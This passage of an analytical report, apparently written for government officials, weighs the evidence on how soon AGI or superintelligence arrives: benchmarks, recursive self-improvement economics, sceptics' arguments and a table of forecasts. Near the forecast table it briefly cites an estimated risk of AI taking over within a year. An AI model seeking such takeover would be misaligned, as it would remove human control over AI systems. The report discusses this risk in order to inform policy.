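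Brittle generalisation is harder to test, because the test has to be unlike anything in the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its small interactive games have no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best model at launch scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Brittle generalisation is therefore a much weaker objection than it was, though Astra still does much worse than people on this test.

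Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes a model its observations and keeps its notes. The foundation uses its standard harness to compare models on equal terms, while the higher score came from a harness with context-management features that OpenAI designed. Since the model was the same, most of its errors on the standard harness probably came from losing track of what it had seen rather than failing to infer the rules. That suggests outside software can supply some of the memory that a model lacks. But remembering a short game is much easier than remembering a year in a job.

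Continual learning has changed less. A person in a new job improves for months, but a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed once the company releases it. The model knows what happened last week only if software adds notes about it to the model's input. Ramez Naam, a futurist who is usually optimistic about technology, writes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest essay on Noah Smith's blog, that the most powerful models still struggle to learn reliably from experience, need far more training data than people do, and fail in surprising ways on tasks that people find straightforward.

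No established measure tracks continual learning the way ARC-AGI-3 tracks the handling of new games. Hallucination is hard to measure because the rate of false statements depends on which questions people ask and whether the model may decline to answer. Errors have not disappeared, as OpenAI's warning about its unverified mathematics manuscripts shows. Metacognition has no agreed test. If Horowitz and Kahn repeated the second half of their list today, nobody would have good measurements to show whether they were right.

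### Marcus and LeCun

Marcus (2025) considers distribution shift, the difference between training examples and new cases, the core weakness of neural networks, and he has written about it for nearly 30 years. He took a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers as confirmation that reasoning models had not overcome it. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, his first requirement for AGI is a reliable ability to apply abstractions to new cases, whether or not they resemble the training data. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) reports that he still disputed the claim that Astra is AGI.

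ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to what Marcus asks for, and its scores disprove the flat claim that language models can't do it, but not his more careful claim about reliability. Once a test's format is public, a company can train a model on thousands of similar games. Fewer of the test's cases are then new to the model, but it hasn't necessarily got better at handling new ones, and outsiders can't tell from the score whether it has. A counterargument is that this distinction may matter little in practice, because if companies can build training material for most kinds of cognitive work, a model could match people at nearly all of it while still being poor at the rest.

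Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026). He has long argued that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves, and that an intelligent system needs an internal model of that world to plan. The mathematical results of 2026 do little to weaken this argument, because proving a theorem about prime numbers doesn't require knowing how physical objects behave.

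Even if LeCun is right, it isn't clear how long the delay would be. He objects to language models as the route to superintelligence, but another route would take decades only if researchers were slow to find it, and language models could help them search. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a narrow system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover a method that learns from few examples and updates its own weights while in use. An article in Lawfare suggests that laboratories and public funders should focus their research agendas on the unsolved problems beneath deep learning, which is sensible whether or not LeCun is right about language models.

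### Why one slow step matters so much

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days and that AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8. The other 20 stay as they were, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k, then

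overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Sceptics like this arithmetic because making the AI better at what it already does soon adds little. In the 80% row, making the AI a hundred times faster instead of ten raises the whole project's speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. But sceptics should also worry a little, because most of the gain comes from automating the last few steps. Progress could look modest for years and then jump when AI takes over a step that had been holding everything up. Even a speed-up of 3.6 would fit a year of research into less than three and a half months.

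The formula also assumes that the project always needs the same steps in the same proportions. A team that could do unlimited thinking might plan its experiments better and run fewer of them.

Some people who warn about an intelligence explosion accept that limited hardware, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns to research could slow or stop one. Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others acknowledge these limits in a paper where they urge governments to prepare for such an explosion, according to an October 2026 report by InfoCom, a Greek technology site. They estimate that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models.

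### Compute and data

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that around 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A laboratory with ten times as many ideas gains little if it can't test more of them. AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

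No one knows how far good thinking can replace experiments. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate this in 2025 from how laboratories responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of training runs. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, and one study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that this saving grew about 2.5 times a year for the largest runs but only 1.5 times for small ones. If the best new methods work only at large scale, a laboratory that automated its research without adding chips might discover excellent algorithms but lack the compute to benefit from them. Another possible explanation is that laboratories looked for methods that suited large runs because they expected to have ever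 more compute. In that case, they might find good small-scale methods if they had a reason to look.

The usual reply to the compute problem is that AI will earn enough to pay for its own chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* imagines a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker, earning $20 or even $200 an hour. Investment in chips would then reach trillions of dollars, and AI workers would help produce them faster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Clark summarises in his newsletter, expects such demand to make compute at least ten times more expensive until robots build most of the supply chain. Patel is describing a boom, but the higher price would also be a bottleneck for a few years, because experiments would cost ten times more too.

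Local politics may slow AI development sooner than economics does. Cunningham and colleagues note that opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Data could also be a limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is actually progress in data, such as filtering out bad text. Developers can get the gain from better filtering only once. Reinforcement learning depends on environments, which are practice tasks with a way to check the result, and AI may be able to build those. Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more environments than exist now. Whether the tasks resemble real work matters more than how many there are.

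### Research judgement

Many researchers say AI lacks "taste", the sense of which questions are worth asking and which results to believe. The evidence is mixed, and most of the evidence in AI's favour comes from AI companies.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published one of the few independent checks, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Still, the results are what one would expect if judgement, rather than engineering, were the bottleneck.

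Naam relies on OpenAI's own records, which cover far more tasks. OpenAI sorted its internal research tasks by how long a person would need. Its models succeeded without human help on only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of about three hours at the same success rate, based on METR's own coding tasks. Epoch's rule of thumb is that this task length roughly doubles with every five more points on its capabilities index. Using that rule, Naam would have expected about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times what OpenAI measured in practice.

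Small failure rates add up over a long project. If each short step succeeds 86% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, ten steps in a row succeed about 22% of the time. A good agent notices and fixes some of its own errors, so the real figure should be higher, but Naam is right that autonomous research needs long chains of such steps.

He admits that the comparison with METR's tasks is not like for like. Staff probably give the models harder tasks as the models improve, which would keep the success rate flat. The data also stop in July, before OpenAI released Astra. I would not infer a lasting plateau from seven months of one company's records, but they are better evidence about research than a benchmark is.

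However, Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. According to figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. If that result is sound, AI is already acquiring some of the judgement it supposedly lacks. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from February 2026, doubts that AI research needs so much judgement. It describes the work as largely finding optimisations, designing and testing experiments, and building software, much of which reduces to software engineering.

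Patel goes further and compares AI research with mathematics. He argues that in every field where a computer can check the answers and a model can practise thousands of times, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He also calculates that a system that works ten times faster than a person, and works through nights and weekends, does about 50 times as much work in a week.

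The comparison holds only where results are easy to check. A computer can quickly test whether new code runs a model faster, but testing a new architecture at full size may take months. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems whose solutions are easy to check, producing "growth spurts" that end when the easy gains run out. For example, if the code that runs a model uses only half of the chips' capacity, AI can at most double the code's speed, however capable the AI becomes.

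Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is, which for now is a company. Naam notes that Anthropic's chart of its own research shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the tasks but completing none without human involvement.

### Physical trials

Biology, medicine and engineering need experiments in the physical world. A system could design drugs better than any living chemist, but the trials that show whether a drug works could still take years. The need for such experiments delays the benefits of superintelligence more than its arrival.

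It could also delay superintelligence, though. Naam expects AI to surpass people first where it can learn entirely in software, with unlimited practice and nearly perfect checking. In other fields, the practice material has to come from clinics, factories and laboratories, and only as fast as they work. A system far ahead of people in mathematics and programming but ordinary in biology would not count as superintelligent. It could still be very dangerous or very useful, which is another reason not to base plans on whether AI meets the definition of superintelligence.

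### How strong the feedback is so far

Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors tried to measure whether AI contributes enough to AI research for progress to keep accelerating on its own. METR supported the paper, and two of the nine authors work there. They study a loop with three links, in which better models increase the effective amount of research, more research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better models. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, progress speeds up even when a company adds no people or chips.

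Two of the links have rough estimates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets the return to research at 1. For the link from algorithms to ability, it uses Epoch's capabilities index, on which a model gains about 6.5 points each time efficiency multiplies by 2.7. The remaining link therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

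They then estimate the productivity gain since February 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index, and Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of the 15% threshold. At the index's recent pace of about 16 points a year, reaching that threshold would mean doubling research productivity every three to four months. Anthropic's staff did report a doubling within a few months, but in the Slack polls that METR called very weak evidence.

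The gap between 9% and 15% is less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4% a point, so the loop would need to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Naam's own estimate is similar, at five to ten times.

But the inputs can also be wrong in the other direction. One recent estimate in the paper is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. That change alone lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% that the paper calculates. Research inputs have probably grown faster lately too, which would push the threshold back up. The paper predicts that the return will keep rising as models improve, and doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. I take the result as good evidence that nobody knows whether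 the laboratories have crossed the threshold, though it's somewhat more likely that they haven't yet.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. According to Noahpinion's summary, they find that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) adds a limit that most economic models leave out, the time between one generation of AI and the next. Growth can become infinite at a finite date, as in the more explosive rows of the growth law, only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which is hard to believe given how long training runs and chip deliveries take. Growth can still be faster than exponential without such a date, so the argument excludes the most extreme scenario but leaves many other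 alarming ones possible.

Waiting for visible acceleration before deciding would be a mistake. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number like the reproduction number of an infection. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. A laboratory can pass 1 before its progress looks any faster, and progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1. Naam's argument that AI had shown no sign of speeding up was therefore weaker than it seemed, even before METR reported an acceleration inside Anthropic in November.

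Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, doubts that it matters much whether an intelligence explosion happens. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and nobody counts that as an explosion. If progress continues at its current steady rate, he expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within fairly few years.

The weak point in Smith's argument is the assumption of "steady" progress, because the current rate depends on inputs that multiply every year. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and five more years at that pace would mean nearly 400 times as many. If money or electricity runs short before AI is good enough to sustain its own progress, that progress should slow. This is probably the best reason to expect superintelligence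 in the 2040s or later, and it doesn't depend on language models having permanent limits.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known alternative to short timelines, but their claim is mainly about how quickly AI changes the world. In their April 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, they call even electricity and the internet "normal". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that the word means neither mundane nor predictable. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects their label but is also critical of the superintelligence story.

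Narayanan explained the theory again in July 2026, in a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, separates four stages that run at different speeds:

- Models gain capabilities, which is happening very fast.
- Companies turn the capabilities into products. Programmers use coding agents, for instance, not bare language models.
- Early users find out what the products are good for. Many programmers began by accepting whatever code the AI wrote and later adopted more careful methods.
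- Organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. He expects this to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software.

Narayanan's main example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric generator but kept the old gears and belts, and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, once they had learned to put power wherever the work needed it, rearranged the factory around the assembly line, and changed how they trained and hired workers. He thinks people who expect AI agents to be "drop-in replacements" for employees are repeating the owners' mistake.

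This is why Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat AGI as a useful threshold. Their theory doesn't depend on disappointing models either. In September 2025 they warned that people who had moved towards their position because of GPT-5 might not have understood it. The same month, Horowitz and Kahn cited GPT-5 as support for that position. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is more robust than Horowitz and Kahn's version, because a very strong model like Astra doesn't undermine it.

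In his response to the events of 2026, Narayanan holds that the framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity occurs, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but says he is not losing sleep over it, because no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a reasonable answer about jobs, but it doesn't settle when superintelligence will arrive, because the people he disagrees with are predicting exactly that discontinuity.

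Smith also questions the theory's claim that change will be slow. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines in which adoption, once it made economic sense, raised productivity quickly and was soon complete. Each of these changes was confined to one kind of plant or machine, so the whole economy could still change slowly. But they suggest that "decades" may be too long for particular industries.

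AI research may be one of those industries. The laboratories build the tools, employ the most willing users and can reorganise without outside permission. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI's progress could accelerate on improving algorithms and other tasks that are easy to check, while its value to the rest of the economy grew slowly. People who expect explosive progress and people who expect slow change would then both be right, about different things. High scores on mathematics and code would overstate how much AI could do elsewhere, though they could also understate it if a method discovered while trying to raise those scores turned out to work everywhere.

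Slow adoption could also slow the laboratories, which need revenue, or investors who expect revenue, to keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if progress still depends on more compute, even small obstacles to using the models will reduce the money available for the next ones. In that case, a government that helped hospitals, factories and its own agencies use AI would also bring superintelligence closer, even if it didn't intend to.

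## What do forecasts of AGI and superintelligence say, and how far can they be trusted?

Published forecasts of AGI or superintelligence range from next year to the twenty-second century. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In that scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. On 10 November 2026, the group published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts something close to that scenario. Five days earlier, METR had reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

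Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave figures as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave more cautious figures in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

Larger groups mostly give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events. Its latest AGI dates are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Its AGI dates below come from its 2023 survey, as quoted in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its mathematics date comes from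 its December 2024 survey, as quoted in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast, and each of its two AGI questions included here had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date made, and any condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher, able to take over all AI research | 10 November 2026, if nobody deliberately slows development much | Likely during 2027 |
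| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 10 November 2026, same condition | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | AI much better than humans at almost everything | 16 November 2026, if developers do not slow down | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | Intelligence explosion from better software alone | 27 November 2026 | 10–20% within three years |
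| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | Full automation | 27 November 2026 | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | Same | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | 26 July 2026 | August 2028 |
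| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | 26 July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | AGI, under two definitions | 2023 | Median 2047 or 2116 |
| AI Impacts | AI solves an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | December 2024 | Median about 2054 |

In a lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that AI had produced more mathematical progress in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning research sped up in the same way. He accepts that machine learning is messier and more limited by compute. He puts the risk that AI takes over within the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers go ahead without precautions that would slow them down.

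### Why the dates are so far apart

Forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher only has to take over AI research, most of which happens on computers. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a system to excel in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation that AI struggles with could delay the milestone for years. The forecasts for Metaculus's two questions are four years apart largely because the question with the later forecast includes harder tests, such as assembling a complicated model car.

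AI Impacts' survey of experts produced inconsistent dates for AGI. It asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should be close, but the medians were 69 years apart. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which a given probability would be reached. People who had worked out a view would not give such different answers, and the AI Futures Project concludes that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI.

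The AI Futures Project and Christiano both forecast what happens if nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a successful slowdown would not prove them wrong. For an official with the power to slow it, these are forecasts of what follows from doing nothing. The AI Futures Project settled on this condition only in August 2026. Until then, some of its forecasters had assumed development at full speed, while their published notes implied that they allowed for delays.

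The Forecasting Research Institute's condition is easier to overlook. Its panel gave a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the dates in the table assume that it does arrive by then. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and their unconditional median must be later than that. (The sum is rough, because it combines medians from different questions.)

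Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the people with the most alarming forecasts belong to a small circle of nonprofits, and that even in that circle most people think catastrophe is more likely to be years away than months. Some of the remaining differences come from when people were asked. AI Impacts' respondents had not seen any of the models of 2025 or 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before GPT-6 Astra, the Riemann proof and METR's report.

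Comparing medians also overstates how much forecasters disagree about the next few years. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. But when Patel asked about an intelligence explosion within about three years, Erdil put the probability at 10 to 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge, and that even Erdil's probability was high enough to require a plan.

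### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

After many readers took *AI 2027* to mean that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AGI in 2027, they added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast's median can be later than its most likely year because AGI can't arrive in the past but could take many decades.

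A month later the group released a new model with three stages:

- AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The model finds the date by extending METR's time horizons until they reach a length that the forecaster thinks would be enough. It then adjusts for slower growth in compute, for AI's help with research, and for the chance that each doubling comes faster than the last.
- AI acquires the research taste of the best human researcher.
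- AI improves itself, at a pace that depends on whether its taste gets better faster than new ideas get harder to find. This is much the same contest as the one between λ and β in the growth law.

The forecasters run the model many times with different parameter values. Some runs reach superintelligence within months of the second stage, while in others the intelligence explosion stalls until the company gets more compute.

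*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that its new model's median date for full coding automation is three to five years later than the previous model's. This is due more to a change in the modelling than to events. The new model assumes that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. Eli Lifland adjusted the model's median of late 2030 to mid-2032 for his own forecast, to allow for errors in the model and shortages of data. He gave a 10% chance of automation by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until 2085 or later. His range for this single milestone spans nearly 58 years, more than twice the gap between 2027 and the expert panel's 2050.

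METR's Thomas Kwa reduced the model to eight parameters in February 2026. His version, listed in METR's *Notes* (2026), predicts that AI will be doing 99% of AI research in about 2032. The original model's late dates evidently did not come from its complicated parts, but the two models have too much in common for Kwa's result to count as independent support.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main evidence was METR's revised time horizons and the results of new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought was needed to automate coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

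If the 80% horizon grows from Claude Opus 4.6's roughly 70 minutes with a constant doubling time, reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12.3 more doublings, or 68 months at 5.5 months each. Reaching one working year takes 10.7 doublings, or 43 months at 4 months each. Together, the two changes bring the date forward by about two years. Roughly a quarter of that comes from Kokotajlo's revised guess about the horizon at which a company would no longer need programmers. Nobody can measure that horizon, although METR can measure a doubling time.

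Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead came to see this as a serious flaw. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, they conceded that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to full automation, and gave most weight to uplift instead, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift in August was only 1.2, the date is just a year later, in May 2029. If instead the doubling time is 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest, the date is November 2027.

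The new measure therefore depends less on a guess about the end point and more on what engineers report about themselves. By August, the group's forecast timelines were only slightly shorter than in April.

METR's November report changed the forecasts far more. Lifland and colleagues read it as showing that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times faster, a speedup that came five months earlier than *AI 2027* projected. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo, who had given an even chance of one before 2029, now also thinks 2027 is likely.

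The group estimated the date of that milestone in several ways. Extending the recent growth in research taste along a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research gives late 2027, and extending its engineers' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group also selected only the runs of its full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those runs is February 2027, but it is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

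The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November below 4%. A result that unlikely under the model may mean that the model is wrong or that the measurement is, and METR's measurement is rough. If the speed-up was 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI itself would have contributed a factor of only about 1.2, no more than the sceptics had expected. The authors say they published in a hurry, may have made modelling errors, and could not establish why their model's forecast had missed.

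The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that anyone who needed METR's report to change their mind had ignored months of similar statements from Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a bit harsh, since those companies stand to gain from such statements and METR's report was the first outside check. But forecasters who shift their estimate by three years because of one report either gave too little weight to the earlier evidence or are giving too much to the report.

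### Who has been right so far

In the last two years, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The largest miss in the table is in AI Impacts' last row, where more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, so even allowing for Alpöge's part in the work, the estimate was more than 25 years too late. Todd, writing a month before the proof, had given AI only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt with one of the few correct predictions, made in July 2025, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". In August Schmidt was telling Washington to stop obsessing over AGI, which shows that someone can forecast the technology accurately without supporting a race for it.

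Todd also belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose questions have fixed dates and numbers. He predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath problems would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

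These misses count for less than their number suggests, because they all come from the same 18 months and a single unexpected acceleration would raise mathematics scores, time horizons and revenue together. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend lasted, and anyone who hedged in the same way would have underestimated progress on almost every question. Forecasters who expected the faster trend to continue were right about one large thing, which is weaker evidence of skill than a dozen separate successes. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and those effects are closer to what Horowitz and Kahn care about.

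The longer record is more mixed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which looks far better now than it did for most of the years since. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wrote a careful report in 2020 with a median forecast of 2050. By November 2026 she was saying that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

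*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to grade. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70 and 90% in August. The result depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February. They are grading their own work, but some of the figures are easy to check. The scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

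In the first grading, AI's contribution to the speed of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, but by November its authors thought that contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Real progress may have been that uneven, but it seems more likely that at least one estimate was poor. Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how much AI speeds up research, so the scenario's good grades on other measures are weak evidence about 2027. The scenario did worse on politics. It had China merging its AI companies' work into a national effort by mid-2026, and its authors acknowledge that there is no sign of this.

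Naam thinks the forecasters are extending the wrong measurements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares their curves with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He used little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable records, while METR examined only Anthropic and relied heavily on well-specified tests, so his findings and METR's could both be correct. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to do the messy work Naam measures, so his data deserve more weight than they get in the November forecasts.

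Some forecasts can soon be checked. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says that no other AI company has an official date and gives reasons to doubt this one. There is a case for Nobel-level ability in mathematics, but not yet in most other disciplines, and Anthropic's staff told METR in the autumn that Claude still contributed mainly as an assistant. Todd's rule is that what company leaders promise in six months arrives in six to eighteen, which would make Anthropic late by about a year rather than decades.

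Senator Blumenthal's claim is harder to judge because he didn't define AGI. In September 2024 he said AGI was "here and now" and cited predictions that it would arrive in one to three years, a window that closes in September 2027. The people who declared on X that coding tools were AGI would say he was right by the end of 2025, while Lindsay would say he could never be right. Statements like this can alarm a committee even though nobody can check whether they came true.

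### What an official can use

None of these forecasters has a record good enough to justify planning around their date. The useful figure is the probability each gives to the next few years, and these probabilities differ less than the median dates suggest. Erdil, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, still gives it a 10 to 20% chance within three years. Christiano gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance within one year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, who has argued at length that today's models learn badly on the job, expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026). Even Kokotajlo gives an almost 50% chance that AI research won't be fully automated in 2027.

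A government should not ignore a 10% or greater chance that something this consequential happens before 2030, even if it probably won't happen until the 2030s or much later. Officials should expect the forecasts to keep changing, since the AI Futures Project changed its own four times in under a year, once to a later date. They can apply Zvi Mowshowitz's test for a plan without picking a year: the plan should not need more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and it should have a fallback if 2027 passes without superintelligence.

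## Would the first country to build superintelligence gain a lasting lead?

Even if superintelligence is near, a government has a reason to race for it only if being first brings an advantage. The largest would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. A smaller lead could still be valuable, but only a lasting one would justify racing regardless of the consequences.

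### The case for a lasting lead

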